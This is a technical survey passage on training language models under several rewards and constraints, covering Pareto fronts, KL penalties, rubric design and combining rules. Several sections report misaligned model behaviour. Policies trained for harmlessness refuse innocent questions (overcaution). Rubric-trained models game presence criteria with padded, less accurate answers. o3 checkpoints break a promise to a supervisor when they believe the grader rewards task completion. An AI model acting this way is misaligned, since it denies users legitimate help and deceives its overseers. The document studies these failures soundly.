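The simplest check is to train on each reward alone. If a run misses its reward's threshold, the threshold is probably too high. Passing this check is only weak evidence that the thresholds can be met together, as the example of A and B shows when both thresholds are 0.8.

Developers can then look for a single policy that exceeds every threshold by some margin. That policy must satisfy E(r_i) ≥ b_i + ρ_i for every constraint, where each slack ρ_i is positive. This is Slater's condition, the assumption behind the earlier guarantee that the right multipliers yield the best permitted policy.

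Latham and Moharrami show how to certify the condition when the rewards are only estimates. For a single constraint, they consider the policy that always picks the response with the highest estimated reward, and subtract the threshold and a bound on the estimation error from its average estimated reward. If the result is positive, the condition holds, at the confidence level of the error bound. With a safety threshold of 0.6 in the example, this policy always picks B, and its average is 1.0. An error bound of 0.15 leaves 0.25, so the check succeeds. An error bound of 0.5 leaves −0.1, so the check fails even though B is well above the threshold. A failed check may therefore mean only that developers need more data.

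A single policy has to clear every threshold. If both thresholds in the example are 0.6, the most slack a policy can have on both at once is 0.044, which the mixture with one A in nine achieves. A certificate would need error bounds smaller than 0.044. Latham and Moharrami derive their bounds for rewards that are linear in fixed features of the text, so the bounds do not automatically apply to reward models whose features are also trained.

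The slack also limits how large the multipliers can be at the solution:

Σ ρ_i·λ_i ≤ g(0) − J

Here g(0) is the best value of the main reward minus the KL penalty when there are no constraints, and J is the same quantity for the policy with slack. In the example with β = 0.1 and a safety threshold of 0.6, g(0) is 0.864. Always giving B has a value of 0.061 and a slack of 0.4, so the right multiplier is at most (0.864 − 0.061)/0.4, or about 2.0. It was actually 0.93. If the multiplier in a run kept rising far above 2.0, the cause would be a failure to find or learn the safer responses, or multiplier steps that were too large, and not the threshold. The bound goes to infinity as the slack approaches zero, so it doesn't help when the slack is very small.

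Before training, developers can also classify pairs of rewards as aligned, orthogonal or in conflict. A pair is aligned if a high score on one reward promotes a high score on the other, orthogonal if it permits one, and in conflict if it rules one out. This classification is partly a matter of judgement.

### Counting disagreements between scorers

Preference data allow a quicker check. *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) defines a pair of responses as reward-consistent if the preferred response has the higher reward on every objective. In the HelpSteer2 dataset, 60% of pairs were not reward-consistent for helpfulness and harmlessness. Reward consistency matters because of the covariance law. When a policy chooses between only two responses, the covariance of two rewards is positive exactly when both are higher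 for the same response.

A policy may be able to meet the thresholds together even when the count of disagreements is high. In the cleaning-products example, helpfulness and safety disagree on five of the six possible pairs (all except C and D), but a policy can still average 0.64 on both.

Xu and colleagues tested how inconsistent pairs affect training. They started with a model trained to be harmless, then trained it for helpfulness on different sets of pairs. They measured the harmless rate, which is the share of safe responses to harmful requests, and the win rate, which is how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an earlier model.

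| Pairs used for helpfulness training | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All original pairs | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Only inconsistent original pairs | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Only consistent original pairs | 91.0% | 43.4% |
| New consistent pairs | 84.4% | 71.1% |

In the first four rows, large gains in helpfulness came with large losses of harmlessness, but the last row suggests that most of the loss was avoidable. For that run, Xu and colleagues sampled eight new responses to each prompt and built consistent pairs from the new and old responses. The resulting model was nearly as helpful as the one trained on all the original pairs, and its harmless rate was 28 points higher. That rate was still 6 points below the starting model's, so a smaller trade-off may remain.

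Developers can make the same count on a model's own responses. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) scored a model's responses before it was trained on any of the rewards, and measured how often two scorers ranked a pair of responses the same way. Chance would give 50%. The harmlessness and helpfulness scorers agreed on only 26% of pairs, and the humour and helpfulness scorers on 36% to 38%. For summaries, the scorers for quality and faithfulness to the source agreed on about 44%. These counts were informative about the trade-offs found after training. For two summary scorers that agreed on 43.8% of response pairs, even separate models trained for different weightings ended up with similar scores, so there was little to trade off.

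The count does not show why scorers disagree. The harmlessness and helpfulness scorers agreed about as often on HH-RLHF as on BeaverTails. The prompts in BeaverTails are harmful, so refusing them is correct. On HH-RLHF, policies trained mainly for harmlessness also refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness scorer used in training gave these refusals high scores, but a second harmlessness scorer gave them low ones. Part of the conflict on HH-RLHF therefore came from a faulty scorer, and developers who treated that part as a trade-off would give up helpfulness without making anyone safer.

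Agreement also changes with the policy. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) reports that, among models trained in different ways, the same reward dimensions agreed substantially more often on some models' outputs than on others'. The agreement count therefore needs repeating during training, like the correlations in a redundancy audit.

### Does more sampling remove the conflict?

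If a conflict exists only because the policy rarely produces good responses, sampling more responses should help. When Xu and colleagues increased the number of samples from 2 to 16 for general prompts, they found a consistent pair for more and more of the prompts, even with four objectives.

In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) got a different result for prompts written to test safety. They sampled 16, 32 and 64 responses to each prompt and had a model rate their helpfulness from 1 to 5. Over 30% of responses got the lowest score, and larger samples did not raise the best attainable helpfulness. Huang and colleagues conclude that the prompt itself limits which combinations of rewards are possible.

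The two results are compatible because a consistent pair needs only one response that beats another on every reward, and both responses may score badly. D and C form such a pair, but finding them doesn't help a policy reach 0.8 on both rewards. The prompts also differed. A question about software can have an answer that is both safe and very helpful, while a request for help with a crime may not.

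More samples from one policy can't prove that no better response exists. If the policy gives an answer like D once in 10,000 attempts, 64 samples have less than a 1% chance of including it. Training gives some further evidence. When Huang and colleagues trained models on safety and helpfulness data together, the harmless rate was above 99% and the helpfulness win rate was 53% to 54%, whether they had selected the training pairs from 16, 32 or 64 samples. A model trained only for helpfulness had a win rate of 68% but a harmless rate of 30%. A real trade-off would produce results like these, although all the training responses again came from the same starting model.

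Huang and colleagues then rewrote safety prompts to include a second request that allows a helpful answer. Training on these prompts raised the average overall reward by 4.6%. The rewritten prompts give the policy more training examples where it can be both safe and helpful, but they don't change which answers are possible for the original prompts.

### Conflicts written into the specification

A conflict can also start in the specification, the document that describes how a model should behave. Developers often write a specification and then have judge models reward responses that follow it. If two of its principles contradict each other, the rewards based on them will too.

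Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched systematically for such contradictions. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. Three language models turned these pairs into user requests that force a choice between the two values, and also wrote versions in which the user clearly leans towards one. Filtering left more than 410,000 scenarios, and most of the analysis used a more varied set of about 300,000.

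Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each scenario, another model described possible answers ranging from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and scored the twelve answers on this scale. Disagreement was measured by the standard deviation of the scores for whichever of the two values divided the models more. At least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and most models diverged in more than 70,000.

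Zhang and colleagues checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Three judge models decided by majority vote whether each answer complied. All five models failed to comply in 1.1% of 1,000 randomly sampled scenarios, and in 5.1% of 1,000 scenarios on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. Within the second group, the rate rose from 0.7% at the lowest level of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest.

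When models give very different answers and none complies with the specification, there may be no answer that does. In one example, a request could serve legitimate research but also carried risks. Answering it would violate the safety principles, and refusing would violate the principle "assume best intentions". Developers can't remove such a conflict by adjusting weights, but they can rank the principles to determine which one takes priority.

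The percentages are only a rough guide to how many contradictions exist. The judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers. At the highest level of disagreement, 9.7% of scenarios had five failures, but the share would have been 49.4% if one judge's objection had been enough to count an answer as a failure. The scenarios were also designed to force difficult choices, so contradictions are probably rarer in ordinary use.

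Failure by all five models also doesn't prove that no answer would comply. All five refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which Zhang and colleagues consider a violation of the principle that no topic is off limits. They point out that the specification contains a similar example, about a tobacco company, in which the model should do as the user asks, so by their reading a permitted answer existed. Developers can test for this by asking experts to answer each flagged request and submitting their answers to the same judges. If the judges accept even one answer, the principles are compatible for that request, and the models' training is at fault.

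## Finding what the constraints leave open

Even when a policy can meet all of its constraints at once, they may leave important behaviour undecided. Each constraint limits only an average, and very different policies can have the same averages. In the cleaning-products example, a policy that gives A or B with equal probability averages 0.6 on both helpfulness and safety. A policy that gives A 12.5% of the time, B 7.5%, and C and D 40% each has the same averages. The first policy lists every reaction, with quantities, for half of its users, and the second does so for one in eight. A language model can write far more than four responses to a prompt, so a handful of rewards leaves much more of its behaviour undecided than in this example.

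In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google named the general problem underspecification. They trained image classifiers and other models repeatedly, changing little more than the random seed, which sets the random choices in a run. The models did equally well on ordinary held-out data but differed on stress tests, such as classifying corrupted images.

### How training breaks a tie

With a KL penalty, the formula for the optimal policy gives the ratio between two responses:

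π_λ(y_1)/π_λ(y_2) = π_ref(y_1)/π_ref(y_2) · exp((R(y_1) − R(y_2))/β)

The two versions of D in the earlier example, one honest and one citing an invented source, had equal rewards, so training kept the ratio of their probabilities under the reference policy. If that ratio is nine to one in favour of the honest version, it stays nine to one however small β is.

Now suppose the helpfulness scorer gives higher scores to answers with citations, so inventing a source raises the reward by 0.1. With β = 0.05, the ratio of D answers without an invented source to those with one falls by a factor of e², or about 7.4, from 9:1 to 1.2:1. Invented sources then appear in 45% of D answers instead of 10%.

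The shift depends on the reward gap divided by β. A gap of 0.01 multiplies the ratio by 1.22 at β = 0.05 and by 7.4 at β = 0.005. Large multipliers, such as those from impossible thresholds, also increase the shift by enlarging the gap.

Without a KL penalty, the outcome of a tie depends on the path training takes. A simple policy might store one adjustable number, a logit, for each response and turn these numbers into probabilities. If two tied responses have probabilities p_1 and p_2, an ordinary gradient step of size η changes log(p_1/p_2) by η·A·(p_1 − p_2), where A is how far their shared score exceeds the policy's average. So while both score above average, the more common response becomes even more common relative to the rarer one. Sampling adds noise. If the version with the invented source makes up 2.5% of all responses, about two-thirds of groups of 16 samples don't contain it.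 These effects are harder to predict in a neural network because it shares parameters between responses.

When the reward is very loose, chance can greatly affect what a model learns. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model 60 times, from the same starting point and on the same prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9, without any criteria. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. After training, the identities it claimed ranged from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China. Zhong calls this a toy project, and it probably exaggerates the effect of chance, because each model's standards could change along with its answers.

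*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) compared over 100 training sequences in more than 250 unfamiliar environments and found that salient features drive how agents generalise, so the outcome isn't purely random.

### When unscored attributes fall to their minimum

When scores tie, an unscored attribute stays roughly where it was. If the attribute competes with the scored ones, the result can be much worse. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes that people value and a reward, or proxy, that covers only some of them. All the attributes draw on a limited shared resource, and each has a minimum value.

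Their first theorem is that if optimisation converges to a final state, every unlisted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some of the resource, which could then raise a listed attribute. That would increase the proxy, so the state could not have been the optimum.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a content recommender that people value for ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy that the recommender optimizes includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 and the other two at 7, and none can fall below zero. The true value is then 16. As the recommender shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the true value rises to 20, where all four equal 5. It then falls to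 14.1, where revenue and engagement are at 7.07 and the other two are at zero. The proxy rises the whole way, from 2 to 14.1.

A second theorem gives conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true value below any chosen level. Roughly, the conditions are that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad, and that some attribute missing from the proxy has a low enough minimum.

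Language-model training often departs from these assumptions:

- The attributes may not compete. Moving from C to D improves both helpfulness and safety, and an honest answer need not be less helpful than one with an invented source. A length limit, on the other hand, makes everything in a response compete for space.
- Optimisation may be incomplete. A KL penalty shifts the odds by a finite factor, so it does not eliminate an attribute just because dropping it gains a little reward.
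- The proxy may stop rising. The proof needs a proxy that always increases with every listed attribute. Once a response meets every criterion in a pass-or-fail rubric, taking more from the unlisted attributes gains nothing.

The theorems are therefore most relevant when space or effort is scarce, the reward has no cap and β is small.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. One is to hold every unlisted attribute constant, which a KL penalty does only roughly. The other is to revise the proxy during optimisation so that it always lists the attributes that add the most value per unit of resource. At the start of the example, the two listed attributes each add 0.5 per unit and the others 0.07, so the proxy is good. When all four attributes reach 5, they add equal value per unit, and developers should stop optimising. This second remedy is guaranteed to work only if the optimiser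 doesn't waste resources and reviews are frequent relative to the optimiser's speed. At each review, someone also has to assess all four attributes, including those that were too hard to put in the reward.

### Rubrics that mostly reward inclusion

Rubrics can have a systematic gap of this kind because it is much easier to list the facts a good answer should contain than every way an answer could be misleading or padded. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, classified 12,956 criteria from the rubrics for 500 prompts. Presence criteria reward a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Absence criteria penalise undesirable content or require the judge to check that a claim is true. Criteria carrying 1.1% of the weight fitted neither group.

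| Type of criterion | Share of rubric weight | Satisfied before training | Satisfied after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Absence | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

With these weights, the improvement on presence criteria raises the average score by about 13 points, while violating every absence criterion would have lowered it by only about 4. A policy could therefore gain reward by adding material even if much of it were wrong.

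Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether the answers had improved overall by using three strong judge models to compare the trained model with the original, with and without the rubric. In the medical run with the more accurate training judge, the judges chose the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the original on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were more complete (+1.07) but less factually correct (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91).

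A preference for short answers could explain part of this disagreement, but would not easily explain the lower rating for factual correctness. Errors by the training judge are also unlikely to explain all of it, because that judge agreed with the panel on about 92% of criteria. With a weaker training judge, overall quality fell roughly twice as far in medicine and five times as far in science. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between presence criteria and lower quality as correlational, and trained each configuration only once.

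Even a presence criterion may fail to require what it is meant to. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives the example of a patient who asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion required the model to ask where the patient lives. The response only noted that guidelines differ between regions, yet the judge marked the criterion as met.

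They tested how common this is with 1,000 responses that had received credit during training. GPT-5.5 edited each response in two ways. One edit deleted everything needed to meet the criterion, and the other deleted only generic statements, as a control. The reward judges then scored both versions.

| Reward judge | Credit kept after deleting required content | Credit kept after deleting generic statements |
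|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

If a response keeps its credit after the content a criterion requires is deleted, the two versions tie on that criterion, and any small advantage of the emptier one, such as brevity, can decide between them. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, including the required content in these responses earned on average only about 18% of the criterion's nominal reward. Some deletions may have left traces of the required content, which would make the problem look worse than it is.

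### Different aims with the same reward

Constraints can also leave a policy's goal open. If a grader rewards exactly what users want, a model that tries to serve users and a model that tries to please the grader write the same responses. They behave differently only when they believe that the grader rewards something other than what users want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, created such a difference by changing models' beliefs. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing tasks and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

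The models were checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. In 14 coding evaluations, mostly about harmless matters of style, the influence of the grader's supposed preferences also tended to grow during the run, while the influence of other authorities' preferences changed comparatively little.

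In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the LessWrong author vigji (2026) attempted the same comparison on the open model Olmo 3, before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project, but it suggests that the result depends on the model or its training.

One explanation for reward-seeking is that it works in many environments. Working out what the grader rewards can earn reward on every kind of task, so training can reinforce it more broadly than a habit that earns reward on only one. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more diverse training can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start, though the rarer it is, the more diversity this takes. Apollo Research's Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring training pressures, offers a way to test such arguments.

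Højmark and colleagues doubt that broader training data alone can remove reward-seeking, because the grader also scores any added prompts on which it and users disagree. If the grader has been corrected to agree with users, a model that predicts the grader well still gets full reward, and if it hasn't, training favours pleasing the grader. Their test offers a way to detect reward-seeking, but each comparison requires two sets of documents and two fine-tuned copies of the model, and it covers only the aims that developers thought to contrast.

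### Looking for open behaviour

Developers can start by listing attributes that matter but that no scorer rates, such as invented sources. This takes expert time, and the list will never be complete. Probably nobody would have listed a preference for particular animals before Kim and Choi's experiments. Comparing whole responses without a rubric, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, can reveal problems missing from the list, but it requires many calls to strong judge models, which have their own biases.

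For each attribute on the list, developers can edit responses so that only that attribute changes, then score both versions. The difference in combined reward, divided by β, predicts how much training will shift the log ratio of their probabilities. If the difference is zero, the ratio will stay as it was in the reference policy. If the undesirable version scores higher, training will make it more likely relative to the other version. This test requires no training, but an edit can accidentally change other attributes, so developers also need control edits like Fan and Yoon's.

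A check that takes more compute is to train several policies with different seeds and compare them on the listed attributes. If policies at the same point on the Pareto front differ on an attribute, the constraints leave it open. Agreement between seeds is weaker evidence that the constraints settle the attribute, because every run starts from the same reference policy. For example, when the two versions of D tie, every run that reaches the optimum has the same nine-to-one ratio, even though the constraints favour neither version.

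Developers can get around this by giving the attribute a small reward in one run and an equal penalty in another. With a reward of 0.1 and β = 0.05, invented sources would appear in 45% of D answers in the first run and 1.5% in the second. If the original rewards stay the same in both runs, they leave the attribute open. This takes two extra runs for each attribute, or for each group of attributes tested together.

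### Closing the gaps

When developers know what a response must not contain, they can add a penalty for it. A threshold may work better than a small weight, because a more complete response then can't make up for having more false claims. The main difficulty is checking, since a judge can often confirm that a fact is present from one sentence but has to check every claim to confirm that none are false. Mistaken penalties can also push a policy towards short or evasive answers. Mahmoud and colleagues propose targeted negative criteria as a next step but have not tested them.

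To avoid giving credit for missing content, Fan and Yoon have the judge score each criterion on whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it, and they use the lowest of the three scores. Their full method also trains on pairs of prompts that differ in one important fact, adds a reward based on whether another model can answer questions from the response, and revises the rubric between stages. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, was 6 to 20 percentage points higher than after training with a fixed rubric judge. The method requires more judging at every step and new prompts and questions. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from using the lowest score.

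Developers can also prepare for gaps they haven't identified by training against the worst reward consistent with the evidence. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the true reward is unknown but has a correlation r with the proxy on the reference policy's behaviour. If we rescale the proxy P and the true reward R to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference policy, then

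R = r·P + √(1 − r²)·U

where U is the unknown part, which also has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and is uncorrelated with P. A new policy π multiplies the probability of each response by some factor L = π/π_ref. In the worst case, U is low exactly where L is high for reasons that P does not explain. The true reward therefore rises by at least

r·E_π(P) − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − E_π(P)²)

where χ² is the average of (L − 1)² under the reference policy. Liu and colleagues train the policy to make this lower bound as high as possible.

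If helpfulness is the proxy in the cleaning-products example and the reference policy gives all four responses equally often, a policy that always gives A has an E_π(P) of 1.45 and a χ² of 3. If r is 0.9, the true reward rises by at least 0.90 standard deviations. If r is 0.5, the lower bound is −0.09, so the true reward could fall. A smaller shift from the reference policy is safer. Multiplying each of the reference policy's probabilities by 1 + 0.73·P produces a policy that gives A 52% of the time, D 26%, C the rest of the time, and B never. The second term is then zero, and the true reward rises by 0.37 standard deviations even if r is 0.5.

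In tests on five environments, the method had better worst-case results than an earlier one that penalises distance from the reference policy. Its main drawback is that a lower r gives more protection but permits less improvement. Developers also have to guess r, because measuring it would require the true reward. The bound does not cover responses that the reference policy never gives. The method also does not correct bad behaviour in the reference policy that has no effect on the proxy score. If two responses have the same proxy score, moving the ratio of their probabilities away from the reference policy's ratio raises χ² without raising E_π(P), so the best policy keeps that ratio.

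One variant assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Developers can then see which features the worst-case reward depends on, but they have to list the features first, and the variant doesn't protect any attribute they leave out.

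## Choosing a rule for combining the constraints

Developers also have to decide how to turn several scores into one training signal. In the cleaning-products example, D wins under equal weights and B wins if safety strictly comes first. If average safety only has to reach 0.6, a mixture of D and A wins.

### What weighted sums can reach

A weighted sum suits rewards that developers are willing to trade at a fixed rate. A common objection is that it can't find every good trade-off. *Harmony Harness* (2026), a paper on automatically improving the software around AI agents, says that a weighted sum can miss whole regions of the Pareto front if the front is non-convex, meaning that it has a dent.

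Suppose training never discovers D, so only A, B and C are available. With a weight of w on helpfulness and 1 − w on safety, the combined scores are:

- A: 0.2 + 0.8w
- B: 1 − 0.8w
- C: 0.55

The higher of A's and B's weighted scores is always at least 0.6, so no weights select C. Yet neither A nor B dominates C, because A is less safe than C and B is less helpful than C. The objection is correct for single responses.

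It fails for averages, because a policy that gives A and B equally often averages (0.6, 0.6), which is better than C on both rewards. C is therefore not on the front of policies, and the weighted sum correctly excludes it.

This holds in general. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that if policies can choose at random, the averages they can achieve form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents, so every policy on its front maximises some weighted sum with positive weights. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) describes the same geometry for long-running tasks. The corners of the front are policies that never randomise, and the policies along each edge mix those at its two ends.

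Dents in the front matter when policies can't mix behaviours. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested Q-learning, which learns the value of each action and normally picks the best one, in small discrete environments. Weighted sums with 11 weight settings missed solutions in the dented part of the front. A language model can mix behaviours because it samples its responses, although a network of limited size may not be able to represent every mixture.

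Dents also matter if every response has to be balanced. Under the even mixture, half of the users get a list of dangerous reactions with quantities and the other half get a refusal. To prevent this, developers can score each response by its lower reward, min(r_1, r_2). A and B then score 0.2 each, so their mixture also averages 0.2, and C wins with 0.55. If developers instead average each reward over the responses before taking the minimum, the mixture scores 0.6 and beats C. Developers therefore have to decide whether to apply a rule to each response or to the average rewards.

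The choice of rule also affects how hard the policy is to train. Taking the minimum for each response gives an ordinary reward. Non-linear functions of averages are harder to optimise, because sampled responses don't directly give an unbiased estimate of the gradient (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026, *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*).

### When the best policy is a mixture

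A weighted sum may be unable to select a particular mixture on the front, even though every mixture there maximizes the sum for some weight. Suppose only A and B are available, and average safety must be at least 0.6. The best policy gives each response half of the time. With a multiplier λ on safety, A scores 1 + 0.2λ and B scores 0.2 + λ. If λ is below 1, the highest-scoring policy always gives A and violates the constraint. If λ is above 1, it always gives B and loses more helpfulness than the constraint requires. If λ is 1, every mixture has the same score, so maximizing the score does not favor the even one. A weight search like that of Roy and colleagues can fail in this way no matter how fine its grid is.

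*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with an agent that moves between three places. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible at a base. From the base it has to move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing between the two moves at random is optimal, and gives each place a third of the time. But if both constraints' multipliers are below 1, the best policy spends half its time at the base. If one multiplier is above 1 and higher than the other, the best policy stays in the corresponding region forever. If both equal 1, all policies tie.

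During training, the multipliers rise and fall around 1 and the policy jumps between these extremes. The constraints hold on average over the run, but the policy at any single step may violate them badly. For a language model, the last checkpoint could therefore be one that always gives A.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by making the multipliers an input to the policy. They train it to do well for every combination of multipliers, then keep applying the usual multiplier update, with step size α, while the agent is in use. Each multiplier then records how far the agent has fallen behind on one constraint, and the agent changes its behavior when the shortfall becomes large enough. They prove that the constraints hold in the long run if some policy exceeds every threshold by a margin. The main reward comes within α·B²/2 of the best possible, where B is the largest gap between any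 single reward and its threshold. In a simulation, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four different regions. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

This suits a robot on patrol better than an assistant. If an assistant switched between A and B to keep its average right, the answer a user got would depend on what earlier users had received.

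Adding a KL penalty is a simpler solution, because it makes the optimal policy unique for any multipliers. If the reference policy gives A and B equally often, the optimal odds of A to B are exp(0.8·(1 − λ)/β). With β = 0.1, the policy gives A 69% of the time at λ = 0.9, 50% at λ = 1 and 31% at λ = 1.1, so a multiplier of 1 now selects the even mixture. With β = 0.01, the policy gives A more than 99.9% of the time at λ = 0.9, so the multiplier has to be ten times as accurate to keep the policy equally close to the even mixture.

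The penalty has to be relative to a fixed policy. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same exponential formula but starts each step from the current policy. Each step multiplies the odds again, so even a slight error in the weights eventually leads to a policy that gives only A or only B.

### Protecting the worst objective

Tchebycheff scalarisation looks only at the objective that is furthest behind. It chooses the policy that minimises

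max over i of w_i·(z_i − E(r_i))

where z_i is the highest average that any policy can reach on reward i alone. It suits developers who want balanced averages and don't know which thresholds to set.

With only A and B available, both z values are 1. A policy that gives A with probability p falls short of these by 0.8·(1 − p) on helpfulness and 0.8·p on safety. The larger weighted shortfall is smallest when p equals the weight on helpfulness, so a helpfulness weight of 0.7 produces a policy that gives A 70% of the time. Under a weighted sum, any helpfulness weight above 0.5 produces a policy that always gives A. Qiu and colleagues recommend Tchebycheff scalarisation mainly because it lets the weights control the result in this way.

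To train with this rule, they add another set of weights that shift towards whichever objective has the largest weighted shortfall. These weights behave much like multipliers, and the final policy can be a mixture. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies a worst-case rule to a different problem, in which the policy must do well under the least favourable of several models of its environment.

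Looking only at the worst objective can leave ties. Suppose two policies both average 0.55 on helpfulness, but one averages 0.55 on safety and the other 0.7. Under equal weights, their largest shortfalls are the same, although the second policy is safer and equally helpful. A smooth version replaces the maximum with μ·log Σ exp(w_i·(z_i − E(r_i))/μ), which counts every shortfall but gives the largest ones the most influence. In tests on resource-allocation problems, *GraphAllocBench* (2026) found this version the most robust on strongly dented fronts, measured by hypervolume.

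The rule also needs the z values, which are unknown at the start of training. GraphAllocBench used estimates and updated them during the run. Errors in these estimates change how the policy balances the constraints. If developers estimate the highest possible helpfulness at 1.4 instead of 1, equal weights lead to a policy that gives A 75% of the time rather than 50%. With an estimate of 1.8 or more, helpfulness alone would determine the training signal, and the policy would always give A.

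There may also be little to gain from choosing the rule carefully. In one *Harmony Harness* experiment, the search ended with a single version of the software that was best on both objectives, so there was no trade-off to resolve.

### Strict ranking

Under a strict, or lexicographic, ranking, a lower-ranked reward counts only when the higher-ranked ones tie. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes it as a way to put safety and ethical limits ahead of helpfulness in fields such as medicine and law. For two rewards, the rule is:

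maximise E(r_2) among the policies that maximise E(r_1)

In the example, ranking safety first makes B win, because its safety score of 1.0 is higher than D's 0.7. B would also beat a response with a safety score of 0.999 and perfect helpfulness. Continuous scores almost never tie exactly, so the second-ranked reward has almost no influence, and noise in the safety scorer can decide the result.

*SPA* (2025) also argues that traditional lexicographic methods are infeasible for language models because developers can't fully optimise harmlessness before starting on helpfulness. It approximates the ranking of the two goals by training on pairs of answers compared on both measures.

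Strict ranking works better with pass-or-fail requirements. If a safety score of at least 0.6 counts as a pass, B and D tie on safety, and D wins because it is more helpful. A weighted sum can then produce the same ranking. If helpfulness is scored from 0 to 1 and passing on safety adds more than 1 point, every response that passes scores higher than every response that fails. Developers can also withhold a reward that is easy to get until the response has met a harder requirement.

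### Criteria that count only together

When a rubric's score is a weighted sum, a response can make up for failing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests an alternative called ProRubric, which sorts the criteria for each prompt into two to five groups. A response earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, and a response that triggers it, for example by delaying urgent care, gets no credit for that group.

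Let q_i be 1 if a response meets criterion i and 0 otherwise. The reward is

R = Σ_k W_k·(product of q_i in group k) / Σ_k W_k

where W_k is the total weight of the criteria in group k. Suppose a group has three criteria, which the policy meets independently with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. A small increase in the chance of meeting the hardest one is worth 0.81 times as much as the same increase in the chance of earning the whole group's weight. For either easy criterion, the figure is 0.18. Under a weighted sum with equal weights, it is 0.33 for all three.

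Before any training, the researchers tested what each rule encourages by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. When they grouped the same criteria without rewording them, naming an item lowered the reward by 0.3 points.

They then trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps with each rule, using three seeds. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria of HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria held out from training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

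| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter responses | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Whole checklist judged at once | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Mahmoud and colleagues had blamed a similar decline on what rubrics leave out. Here, grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the combining rule caused part of the decline. It didn't cause all of it, because every trained model remained well below the untrained one. ProRubric still adds up the scores of different groups, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training.

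The results don't show that all-or-nothing scoring is necessary. Judging the whole checklist at once worked about as well, and so did a version of ProRubric with partial credit for each group (36.3 for appropriateness). None of these rules adds up separate scores for each criterion. In science, where the criteria required derivations, regrouping or rewording single criteria recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for the full method.

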